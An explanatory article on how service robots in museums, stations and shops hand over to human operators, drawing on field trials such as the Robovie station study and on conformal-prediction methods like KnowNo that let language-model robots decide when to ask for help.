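# How service robots in public spaces hand over to human staff

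## What escalation and handoff mean for a robot in public

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production. In public places, service robots now guide visitors, sell goods, deliver meals and parcels, patrol buildings and carry passengers. Most are semi-autonomous, meaning they usually work alone but a person takes over when they cannot handle a situation. Escalation means passing such a situation to a person with more ability or authority. The handoff is when and how that person takes over the task, or the customer, from the robot.

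A museum visitor might stop a guide robot beside an empty patch of wall and ask where the painting has gone and whether it will be back before she flies home on Sunday. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) describes a guide robot whose software sends a language model a prompt containing the robot's purpose, its current location, the areas already visited, notes on the artworks and the conversation so far. The software updates the prompt whenever the robot enters a new area. The prompt's listed contents don't include a restoration schedule, so the robot may not have the information to answer her.

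The language model may still produce a fluent but false answer. Some museum visitors in *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) worried about this with an android robot, although asking it specific questions was also the use they named most often. A visitor who believes a false answer shows overtrust, or reliance on a robot for more than it can do. Designers can restrict the model to reduce this risk, but *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) describes how a major European art museum limited a chatbot to retrieved documents and was left with one that could answer only a small range of questions. Escalation can avoid both problems because the robot can fetch somebody who knows the answer.

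### The steps of an escalation

Before a robot can hand over to staff, someone or something has to detect the problem. Crude rules can often do this when the problem is with the robot's movement. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested a rule that alerts the operator of an exploring robot when it has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in 10. A guide robot has no similarly simple way to detect that it has given a bad answer. The reactions of people nearby might help, but they rarely speak to the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. Customers reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, mostly by smiling, leaning in or talking among themselves. They spoke to the robot after only 14% of the errors, so it would have missed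 most of them if it had relied on spoken complaints.

An operator request is a robot's signal asking a person for help, and its content matters a good deal. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had people write requests on a robot's behalf, then gave the requests to helpers in a browser game. Helpers succeeded 76.2% of the time when they could see part names, room labels or a key to the controls, and 47.9% of the time when they could not. In the repair task, helpers without that information did better when a request described a part's colour and shape as well as naming it. Helpers could not ask questions, which probably widened the gap between the two groups. Still, a message such as "query about the missing picture, Room 4" would be clear to a curator but not to a temporary guard.

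Then the robot has to wait safely. A guide robot should stand clear of the doorway. It should also keep the visitor from leaving, which is harder. Tan, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Person Transfer in the Field*, watched a reception robot tell visitors that a second robot was on its way with free stickers. In several of the 18 transfers they recorded, people walked off and turned back only when they saw the second robot coming. Some said afterwards that they had thought the promise was a joke. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026), a field experiment with a shop robot, recommends making the handoff clear to both the customer and the clerk, for instance with the phrase "A clerk will assist you now".

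When the helper arrives, the robot has to pass on what the visitor asked, what it answered and what it has already tried, along with control. Otherwise the visitor has to start again. The robot need not hand over all control. In the trials by Jiang and colleagues, the operator only placed a waypoint on a map, and the robot drove there by itself, then resumed exploring.

That return to autonomous work is a separate step that designers can forget. Customers physically helped the coffee robot after 44% of its errors. The robot could not recognise this help, and Stiber and colleagues report that some of it caused new errors.

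### Who receives the request

A remote operator watches, advises or steers robots from another place. The operator can be a specialist and can look after several machines at once (the number is called fan-out). *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles, names the drawbacks: a weaker grasp of the situation, no physical feel for the vehicle, delay, and time lost in switching between vehicles. Hearing people can also be difficult. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mobile robot, demonstrated at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, through which a distant operator chatted with visitors. The team had to build a system to isolate and clean up each voice, because an operator listening through a plain microphone array struggles to follow one speaker against the noise.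 The operator could turn the robot and change its height but, for safety reasons, could not drive it forward. Some jobs also require physical work at the robot's location. *Attune* (2026), a study of robot operators' attention, notes that interventions (acts by which a person changes what a robot is doing) are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle.

On-site staff can help physically, know the building and can see the visitor's face, but they lack spare time. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation with two delivery robots, which people must load, unload and sometimes clean. When the dispatch software chose robot missions to minimise delay, 46% of them started when no transporter (the worker who otherwise carries the items) was idle. A rule that used a robot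 only when idle workers could serve it halved the calls to staff and cut delays slightly, mostly by using the robots less. The service times are assumptions, and the requests are routine rather than emergencies, but the difficulty is general because robots that need help take up the time of the staff they are supposed to relieve.

A bystander, someone who is neither the robot's customer nor its staff, is often the closest person but has no duty to help. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested bystander help with a delivery robot staged to get stuck before a puddle full of leaves on a university campus. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look could read what the robot was unsure about. In 15.5 hours passers-by helped 29 times, usually by telling the robot that the way was safe. The researchers' traffic counts imply that roughly 13,000 people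 walked past in that time, though the robot was not stuck for all of it. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and moved on, nine had not realised that it needed help, five thought they should not touch someone else's property, three felt unqualified and three were in a rush. The request was deliberately unobtrusive, so a blunter one might do better, but in earlier laboratory work by the same group people found spoken requests impolite. A bystander may be able to say that a puddle is harmless, but someone passing the guide robot cannot promise when the painting will return.

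The fourth candidate is the robot wrangler, roughly the person who keeps the machine charged, running and out of trouble. Companies advertise for wranglers, and the word has spread through the research literature without an agreed meaning. Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, searched five databases and found 36 research papers that describe wrangling in some way. They sorted the descriptions by who does the work, what it involves, and where and when it happens. In the oldest, the wrangler steadies a laboratory robot with a rope. In others, the wrangler sets up and charges the robot, explains it to the public, tidies up after it or drives it from a distance. Some papers treat wrangler and operator as the same job while others contrast them, and only four mention troubleshooting. Porfirio and colleagues conclude that wrangling is a metaphor covering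 many kinds of labour, and they ask researchers to report who did what. The request is fair, because writing that "a wrangler was present" leaves open whether that person could have answered the visitor, restarted the software or only pressed the stop button.

Their own account of a robot's field trial in a Japanese hat shop describes a clearer arrangement, with two people looking after the robot and two levels of escalation. A local safety person, usually not a robotics expert, used a manual to deal with typical faults and stopped the robot when a child ran up to it. A remote expert handled problems the manual did not cover, such as a loose sensor cable, a software bug or a customer doing something odd. Even the expert often could not fix these quickly, so the local person stayed involved, using a stopgap from the expert while the expert searched the robot's logs for the cause.

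### Missed and needless requests

A robot can get the decision to ask wrong in two ways.

| | The robot asks | The robot does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Help is needed | Justified request: a curator comes and explains where the painting is | Missed request: the robot invents a return date |
| Help is not needed | Needless request: a curator comes to point out the toilets, which are on the robot's map | Justified silence: the robot gives the directions itself |

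Porfirio and colleagues describe a clear case of a missed request involving a help-desk robot. Two small humanoid robots gave directions at the front desk of a university building in 2019. A rare software fault froze the conversation while the robot kept moving its arms, and the robot could not report the fault. A member of the research team was normally close enough to notice, but one day the person in charge had a meeting and nobody else was free. The robot went unsupervised for several hours, and its joints were overheating when that person returned. Other people worked at the desk beside it, but watching the robot was the research team's job.

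Suppose a robot's software estimates the probability *p* that the robot needs help and sends a request whenever *p* passes a threshold. Obvious trouble scores high and smooth running scores low, but some cases in between are ambiguous. A visitor who stays silent for a long time, for example, may be confused or may be reading the label. Lowering the threshold makes the robot ask more often, which catches more real trouble but also causes more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect.

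The threshold for asking for help depends on the harm done by a missed request, *M*, and by a needless one, *N*. If the probability that the robot needs help is *p*, staying silent has an expected harm of *pM* and asking has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*N*, so the robot should ask when *p* is greater than *N*/(*M* + *N*). If a missed request is twenty times as harmful as a needless one, the robot should ask whenever *p* is above about 5%, and many of its requests will be needless. But people who receive too many alerts stop attending to them, and past that point extra requests make it more likely that a real one goes unanswered.

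Reducing both errors together requires better evidence. Porfirio and colleagues describe a robot that had to roll across a stage about a metre high at a fundraising event. The team tuned its edge sensor to balance the risk of abrupt stops mid-show against the risk of a fall into the audience. They also asked the organisers to fit the edge of the stage with a raised lip that the sensor could easily detect.

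Jiang and colleagues did something similar with software. They trained a policy to ask for help mainly when it predicted that the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and that a person's help was likely to make a difference. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in ten-minute sessions. The learned policy raised an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rules, and 63% of its alerts led to useful help, compared with 47%. The study did not count the times the robot needed help but failed to ask. However, the robot covered more ground with the learned policy, 678 square metres compared with 596, so asking less often does not seem to have held it back much.

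### Why public places are hard

Those twenty supervisors had a training session first, but a museum visitor has none and may deal with the robot only once, for half a minute. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) tried to write down what experienced teams know about such settings. Their checklist has 48 topics, grouped by stage (before, during and after the deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people or the site. They revised it after interviews with six experts. One topic asks who will be physically present to handle the robot and what they should do when errors occur. For a trial in a university rotunda, one team member prepared a guide called "what to do when things go wrong" so that the handlers could do simple troubleshooting without her. But more people came than expected, the robot moved more than in any test, and a motor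 overheated. Nobody has yet measured whether teams that use the checklist have fewer failures.

Noise makes speech harder to make out for both the robot and the operator. In the hallway where Tan and colleagues worked, echoes, chatter and face masks made speech recognition so unreliable that visitors gave up and typed. People in groups also talk over one another. Lala and colleagues point out that children need simpler language and that older people may speak slowly or repeat themselves.

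The customer can also be the one who tries to escalate. *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 59 children aged eight to ten, who had to tell a robot to call the researcher back into the room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and made it reply three times that it did not understand. The children rephrased, slowed down, tried politeness and grew frustrated. They ignored the robot for a while or went looking for a grown-up more often than adults had in an earlier study. Yet their ratings of the robot hardly changed between the start and the end of the session, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the failure.

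Adults can give just as little information. When the coffee robot made more than one error in a visit, customers disengaged in 46% of cases, looking at their phones or walking away. Few answered the survey that Stiber and colleagues sent afterwards. This affects every count of missed requests, because if the robot does not ask and the customer leaves without complaining, the log shows an ordinary conversation that ended.

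### What different kinds of evidence can show

Field trials record what a robot and ordinary customers do together, so they are the best guide to whether a handoff works in practice. However, they are small, and the researchers are usually close by. Operating fleets provide numbers on a scale that no trial can match, such as how many robots one operator supervises, but the companies choose which numbers to publish. An accident investigation can reconstruct a single missed request almost second by second, but it cannot show how often the same situation ended harmlessly. Controlled experiments are the surest way to isolate a cause. Ekpo and colleagues, for example, could hold a request fixed and change only what the helper knew. Their helpers, though, sat at a screen with nothing else to do, unlike a museum guard with a queue at the door.

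## A train station robot that calls its operator

A wheeled humanoid robot named Robovie gave directions for six days at the foot of a staircase in a Japanese railway terminal. Its builders, at the research institute ATR in Kyoto, expected it to misunderstand people often, so they gave it a way to call a remote operator. *A semi-autonomous communication robot* (2008) first described the trial, and *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) gave a fuller account. The technology is old, but the trial is still useful because the team counted both missed and needless requests for the operator.

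Most passengers came down the stairs from the platform straight towards the robot, Robovie. It located people using sensors under a 4-by-8-metre area of floor, and spoke louder when a sound meter showed that the station was noisy. The operator watched through six ceiling cameras. Robovie could direct people to 38 nearby places, pointing as it spoke.

### Three layers

The team divided the system into three layers, an idea they adapted from Donald Norman's book *Emotional Design*. The reactive layer controlled the robot's reflexes. It stopped the robot when the bumper touched something or a motor overloaded, and it moved the eyes when somebody touched the body. These reflexes would work anywhere, so nobody needed to update them for the station.

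The behavioural layer contained everything specific to the job. It consisted of small programs, each for one situation, such as greeting somebody or giving directions to the bus stop, and 1,311 rules about which program could follow which. In a typical encounter, the robot approached a visitor, said hello, offered a handshake, perhaps played a game involving touch with a child, asked "Where are you going?" and gave directions.

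People served as the reflective layer. An operator interpreted what visitors said when the robot could not, and developers wrote new behaviours. The team expected to move work from people to software over time, and moved a little during the trial. Visitors kept asking about the vending machines, which the team had left off the list because they were in plain sight a few metres away, so the developers added them.

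The operator, who had a little over two hours of training, sat in front of a screen on which a sphere turned red when the robot called for help. The operator then listened through the robot's microphone and clicked on the behaviour that fitted, and the robot spoke the prepared words. The operator could also steer single joints or compose new sentences, but rarely did because this took so long. Control went back to the software when the visitor had finished. Between calls the operator did not follow the conversations, so a visitor in difficulty got help only if the robot called for it.

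### What made the robot call

Some requests came from faults in the robot's body. Robovie stopped and called the operator when a motor was overloaded or a touch sensor reacted continuously for more than five seconds. The robot offered hugs to children, so a long hug could presumably trigger a call just as a broken sensor could.

The robot also called its operator when its speech recogniser detected a complaint, such as "I don't understand", "That's not right" or "That isn't what I asked". This trigger was weak because it relied on the robot understanding the complaint, when it might have just misunderstood the same visitor. It also relied on visitors complaining, and Shiomi and colleagues found that most people who got a wrong answer just left. Stiber and colleagues observed that customers of the coffee robot rarely complained to it either, although they talked to their companions after 51%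 of its errors.

The team therefore added rules about the order of the robot's own actions. The robot called the operator in three cases:

- It had offered directions twice and heard no answer.
- It had performed more than ten behaviours without getting as far as giving directions.
- It had given directions three or more times in a row.

Any of these can have an innocent cause. A visitor who does not answer may not want directions, and one who ignores the handshake and pats the robot's shoulder can happily use up ten behaviours. Somebody who asks for directions three times may have got a wrong answer twice, or may just be enjoying the robot. At the station it was often the latter, because many visitors mainly wanted to see what the robot could do.

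The rules only require the software to track what the robot has done and whether it registered a reply, without modelling the visitor's face, voice or state of mind. Shiomi and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor who wants the bus stop. The robot greets him and offers directions, but the recogniser detects nothing. The robot offers again, and at the same time the sphere turns red. The visitor repeats his request, the operator hears him and clicks, and Robovie points to the exit after what seems to the visitor like a short delay.

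### With and without the operator

The team alternated time slots with and without an operator available. The robot gave correct directions to 23 of 77 visitors (29.9%) on its own and 62 of 91 (68.1%) with the operator. The scoring was lenient because one correct answer counted as success even if the robot got the same visitor's other questions wrong. But the same rule applied in both conditions, and the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

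When the robot worked on its own, most of its failures came from speech recognition. The system detected 1,571 sentences during the trial and understood 334 of them, or 21.3%. In the laboratory, the same recogniser had got more than 90% of words right against background noise at least as loud as the station's usual 65 to 70 decibels. A better explanation than loudness alone is that people did not talk the way the developers had expected. The recogniser had a vocabulary of about 100 words and a simple grammar. It could handle "Would you tell me the route to Kyoto?" but had trouble with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto". Only 51.3% of what visitors said fitted the grammar and vocabulary, so the recogniser would have failed on the other half even if it had picked up every sound correctly. If that share holds for all the detected sentences, the recogniser understood at most about four in ten of those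 it was built for. Some of the remaining failures came from children who shouted and adults who mumbled.

On a seven-point scale, visitors rated the robot with an operator higher than the robot on its own for understanding them, explaining things and behaving naturally, and rated the two about the same for safety. The robot on its own still scored near the middle of the scale, although it had failed 54 of the 77 people who rated it.

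Shiomi and colleagues report that the operator controlled the robot for 25% of the trial in this mode, or 11,527 of 45,900 seconds. But the robot had nobody to talk to for more than half of the trial. Visitors used it for 20,078 seconds, and the operator was in control for about 57% of that time, or roughly two minutes per visitor. The share is high partly because the operator, once called, stayed until the visitor had finished, even if the problem was a single misheard word.

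The team hoped that a few operators might one day look after hundreds of robots. If each robot needs an operator 25% of the time, a hundred robots would keep 25 operators busy, or 57 if the station were crowded enough to occupy every robot all day. Calls would also overlap well before an operator was fully occupied. If two robots share an operator, each needs help a quarter of the time, and their needs are unrelated, one call in four comes when the operator is already busy. With four robots, more than half do. Passengers arrive by the trainload, so real calls would probably bunch together and overlap more often.

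### Late, missed and needless requests

To judge the requests, the team defined help as necessary when a visitor looked at the robot in silence for 10 seconds after it had spoken, or asked it for directions twice. This happened 85 times.

| When the robot called the operator | Situations | Running total | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 32 | 32 | 37.6% |
| After 10 to 20 seconds | 29 | 61 | 71.8% |
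| Later, but before the encounter ended | 11 | 72 | 84.7% |
| Never | 13 | | |

The published summary gives the favourable 84.7% figure, but the table also shows that the robot never made a request for 13 visitors in difficulty, and that 40 of the 72 requests took more than 10 seconds. Some delay is built into the rules, because the robot has to make two offers and wait after each before it can conclude that nobody is answering. Calling after the first unanswered offer would have been faster but would have taken even more of the operator's time.

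About one in four of the robot's requests for the operator was a false alarm, with 23 needless requests and 72 justified ones. This share is a fairer measure of the operator's workload than the rate of needless requests in situations without need, which was 4.7% (23 of 490). Those situations include moments when nobody had stood on the floor sensors for more than three seconds, and a robot standing alone has little reason to call anyone. With only 91 visitors in this part of the trial, most of the 490 were probably of that kind. Shiomi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to speech recognition errors and to noise in the floor and touch sensors. The software would treat a false footprint, for example, as a visitor who refuses to speak.

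### Why visitors still left without directions

Even with the operator available, 29 of the 91 visitors got no correct directions, mostly because they left before the operator took over. The table above counts a request as made if it came at any time before the encounter ended, so its successes include calls that went out too late, as the visitor was turning away. These visitors were probably more patient than most, and would wait longer than a commuter with a bus to catch. Families came at weekends specially to see the robot, and in the slots without an operator some people stood talking to it for over 20 seconds although it did not react.

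Several visitors complained about the wait in their written comments. Shiomi and colleagues suggest having the robot say "etto", the Japanese equivalent of "well...", while it waits for the recogniser or the operator. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) reports a field experiment in a Japanese shopping mall that compared a guide robot that stayed silent until its answer was ready with one that first said something like "I see" and one that opened with a short phrase fitted to the question. Fillers suit short pauses, but a visitor who has to wait 20 seconds probably needs a better reason to stay.

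The other failure occurred when the recogniser matched a sentence to the wrong entry in its list. The robot then gave directions to the wrong place, but the software recorded a normal piece of guidance, so no rule for calling the operator applied. When the recogniser detected no speech, or rejected a sentence because it fitted none of the expected ones, the robot registered no answer and soon called the operator.

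The 85 situations leave out many of these cases. A visitor who believes the wrong directions thanks the robot and walks towards the wrong exit, without standing in silence or asking again. The 13 missed requests are therefore a minimum, and the robot made less than 84.7% of the justified requests, though nobody can say how much less.

### Operators who watch but do not step in

Even an operator who follows the whole conversation may need to be called. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) at first assumed otherwise but had to give up that assumption, as they report in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*. Their system was an animated character on a screen that listened while a person talked about, say, a holiday, and gave short replies such as "That's great!" or "What type of ramen did you eat?" An operator watched by video and could take over and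 speak through the character. In the pilot experiments, the team told operators to do this whenever they felt the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half of them never did, even during long silences, and users rated the result no better than the character alone. Kawai and colleagues suspect that the operators were new to the situation and too polite to interrupt, and that some could not tell when to step in.

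So the team wrote rules much like those at the station. The software sent the operator a message to take over when the user had been silent for more than four seconds or had given two very short replies in a row. It also did so when the character's last three replies had been stock phrases like "I see", or when its last four had contained neither a question about details nor any expression of feeling. The message included the reason, so the operator knew what to repair. The rules about the character's own replies were an addition to those at the station. The character used stock phrases mostly when it had not understood enough to ask a question, so the software could detect poor understanding by counting them.

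Sixty students then each had an eight-minute conversation. Twenty talked with the character alone, twenty with a human speaking through it throughout, and twenty with the character backed by an operator who could take over only when a message appeared. The human scored highest on all five measures. The prompted system scored above the character alone on all of them, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest. The lowest ratings rose while the highest stayed about the same, so the system mainly helped people who might otherwise have had a bad time.

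In the median session, the operator took over between four and five times and spoke for about three seconds each time. The operator's speech averaged 18.5 seconds per session, or 4% of the conversation, whereas the station operator was in control for 57%. This comparison overstates the later system's advantage, because an encouraging remark is easier to supply than directions, and because the 4% leaves out the time the operator spent listening. But much of the difference comes from handing control back after one sentence, which the station robot could also have been designed to do. Sixteen of the 20 users experienced a takeover, and 12 of them agreed that it had improved the conversation.

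The same operator handled all 20 prompted sessions and knew the purpose of the experiment, so the study shows how a willing person can respond to prompts, but not how a tired or distracted one would. The pilot result matters more for designing a handoff, because it shows that a person watching a live feed may not act. An explicit request with a stated reason seems to help.

### Keeping the operator secret

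Posters told visitors to the station that the team was recording video and sound, but apparently did not mention the operator. Shiomi and colleagues say they "did not explicitly admit" that there was one. They argue that telling people would not have changed much, citing an experiment by their own group in which two-thirds of participants felt that they were dealing with the robot itself and enjoyed it equally whether or not they believed that somebody was operating it. They accept that visitors must know about the operator if a service involves private matters such as personal information, but note that this was an academic trial in which the robot only gave directions.

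The experiment gives weaker support than this suggests. Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues (2007), in *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, told 77 students either that a program controlled a Robovie or that a person did. A program always controlled it. The students spent three minutes touching the robot and moving around it, and could then continue for up to 20 minutes. For 54 of them, what they were told made no difference to their enjoyment. The other 23 felt, at least partly, that they were dealing with a human behind the robot, and those in this group who believed there was an operator enjoyed themselves less and stopped sooner. Nobody spoke, and Yamaoka and colleagues expected knowledge of an operator to matter more if the interaction consisted only of language. Station visitors could see the robot's body and gestures, but its main job was to talk.

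A later study, *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of telling people about the operator. In it, 29 adults played Connect 4 with advice from a robot that a person controlled. The robot told some players this, told others that it was fully autonomous and said nothing about it to the rest. Ratings of its likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly, although groups of nine to eleven people are too small to rule out a difference. When the robot asked players to prove that they were human, those who had heard that it was autonomous made more effort. Many players did not believe the robot. Only three of the 11 who heard the truth thought afterwards that a person had been in control, so a single spoken sentence may not be enough to inform people.

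A visitor may want to know that a stranger can hear what she says to her children in front of the robot, even if knowing this doesn't change how much she likes it. Her enjoyment is therefore the wrong test of whether to tell her. Telling her also seems to do little harm. Kawai and colleagues told users beforehand that an operator would be listening and could take over, and the change of voice was obvious, but the prompted system still did better than the character alone.

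Hiding the operator may also have worsened the station robot's biggest problem, which was that visitors left because nothing seemed to be happening. The robot could not say "I'm getting someone who can help you" without revealing the operator. The team did not try such an announcement, so its effect at the station is unknown, but it would have given people a reason to wait.

### With better speech recognition

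Poor speech recognition kept operators involved for years. In *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context*, by Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2013), a robot that handed out coupons in a shopping mall still needed an operator. Speech recognition has since improved greatly. Lala and colleagues found that their robot misrecognised about 7% of characters when a person spoke from a metre away against loud artificial noise, slightly fewer than with a hand-held microphone in quiet conditions. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, cut a robot's response time in a mall by predicting from the sound of the voice when it was the robot's turn to speak.

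The 7% may not hold outside the laboratory, since the recogniser in the station trial had also passed its laboratory tests. Lala and colleagues took their system to the World Expo in Osaka for six days, but privacy rules kept them from collecting data, so they have no accuracy figure to compare with the 21.3%. They report that the system understood most of what people said. It missed people who spoke too quietly and people who turned to talk to a second robot nearby, whose microphone was not in use. The second robot stayed silent and the conversation stalled. A rule triggered by two unanswered offers would catch some of these failures, and it works equally well with old and modern recognisers.

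Better speech recognition helps less when a robot doesn't notice its own mistake. Robovie's recogniser was so limited that it often rejected a sentence outright, which triggered a call to the operator. A language model can produce a plausible reply to almost anything, so a robot that uses one has fewer obvious failures that trigger a call, but it may still make mistakes it doesn't detect. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, collected nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and two such machines, a social robot and a voice assistant. Observers marked 414 errors, such as interrupting, not responding or saying something that did not fit, but only 224 occasions when a user broke in to correct the machine. Some of those corrections were about behaviour that the designers had intended.

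Several groups have tried to detect the remaining errors from the user's behaviour. The organisers' detector for those conversations used faces, head movements and speech. It found about 40% of the errors in 20 test sessions and raised 163 false alarms, about eight per session. Two competing teams did better. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round of the competition, in which the organisers' baseline used only people's faces to detect whether they were watching something go wrong. It scored 50.4% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and the competitors improved on it.

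Human operators therefore still stand by. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies with language-model robots, found researchers using semi-autonomous control to deal with conversational breakdowns and unsuitable replies. Robovie's rules remain useful for calling the operators, because silence, repeated questions and stalled conversations are easy to count whatever software the robot uses to talk. When a visitor believes a wrong answer, the robot needs some other sign of the problem, such as a statistical measure of the model's uncertainty when it gave the answer.

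## Language-model robots that ask when they are unsure

A language model writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Software can use those probabilities to decide whether a robot should go ahead or ask a person.

The wording of an answer is a much worse guide to how sure the robot is. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a language-model robot, a participant asked the robot whether it was the one near an archway one building away. It replied, "Yes, that's likely me." The model generated the word "likely" just as it generated the rest of the sentence, so the word isn't evidence of considered doubt. Other wrong answers contain no hedge. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes a public transport robot whose developers tried a language model because their hidden operator could not type replies fast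 enough. When they asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, it consistently made up details about the experiment and the researchers.

Developers can instruct a model to admit ignorance, but models do not always follow instructions. The android in *Conversations with Andrea* ran on ChatGPT, which sometimes ignored its instructions, apologised for the confusion and said it was an AI language model, not an android.

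### How KnowNo decides to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that ties the decision to ask to a permitted error rate. In their main example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different actions that the robot could take next, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
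2. The software gives the list back to the model as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each letter.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks one of the remaining options or stops the robot.

Longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities than shorter ones with the same meaning, and the multiple-choice format avoids this problem.

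The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. The developers first collect *N* calibration cases, which are examples where they know the right action. For each case they calculate the score 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score therefore means that the model did badly. They choose a permitted error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

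*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If this score is *q*, the software keeps every action in a new case that has a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

For example, the developers of a station guide robot might have 99 calibration cases and permit 10% errors. Then *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.28. When a visitor asks for the exit to the buses, the model gives "north exit" 0.45, "south exit" 0.35 and the other options 0.20 in total. The robot keeps both exits, so it asks the visitor which one they mean. If the north exit had 0.70 and the south exit 0.15, the robot would point north without asking. If all five options had 0.20, none would reach the threshold, and the robot would also ask.

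The new visitor's request also has a score, although nobody can calculate it yet because the right action is unknown. If the request comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the right action meets the probability threshold of 0.28 and stays in the set. If the person who helps picks correctly, the robot does the right thing for at least 90% of visitors.

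This argument works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right action a probability of only 5%, *q* rises to about 0.95, nearly every plausible option stays in the set, and the robot asks for help most of the time. A poor model therefore makes the robot ask needlessly, but it doesn't push the error rate above the limit the developers set.

The promise has two weaknesses. First, it is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would leave the true rate at 82% or lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold so that 99 sets in a hundred would meet the target. Second, the limit on errors applies to all visitors together, not separately to those the robot serves without asking. If the robot asks about 60 visitors in 100 and acts alone for the other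 40, all ten permitted errors may fall among the 40, and a quarter of its unaided actions would be wrong.

### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo mainly with PaLM 2, a Google model that newer ones have replaced. In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as a request to move "a few blocks". KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. One rival method asked the model whether it was certain and another asked which options were plausible, but neither gave the developers a way to set the error rate.

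The team then used a real robot arm to sort toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, though the model was given only some of them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen handled requests like the one about the bowl. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a fixed level. Ren and colleagues set that level so that both methods would plan equally well.

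| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen, target 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the simpler method, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the toy food trials. Many of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a reception robot would probably ask less often. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing an action, not carrying it out.

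When the team replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen test, without running the real robot, the new model was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever they stood for. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%.

### Reducing the number of requests

Later researchers mostly accepted the method and tried to make the robot ask less often. *LBAP* (2024) called KnowNo a basic baseline and added a check on whether each action was feasible. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) retrained the language model itself. It used a small model, Gemma3-1B, to move a simulated robot around a grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Before retraining, the model gave a high probability to a wrong action in every test question. As a result, conformal prediction always kept all six possible actions, and the robot met its 95% target only by asking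 at every step.

Ordinary training on the task cut requests to 12.7% of steps. Wang and colleagues then added a training penalty for leaving a wrong action in the set beside the right one, which cut requests to 9.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from making the model better at the task. Because a mission takes several steps, the robot still completed only about half of its missions without asking anyone.

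The permitted error rate has a large effect on how much work the robot creates for people:

| Target share of missions done correctly | Steps with a request, ordinary training | Steps with a request, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

The special training removed nearly three-quarters of the requests for help at the loosest target but only 7% at the strictest, so it helps least where mistakes are serious enough to justify a strict target.

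Ren and colleagues considered their method's main limitation to be that it worked only if the model received the relevant objects as text and the robot could carry out the proposed actions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a model that accepts images as well as text. Its software samples movements the robot could make, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. The model then assesses which result fits the task, and the system again uses conformal prediction to determine which options remain. The options therefore come from movements the robot can attempt, rather than from actions proposed by the language model.

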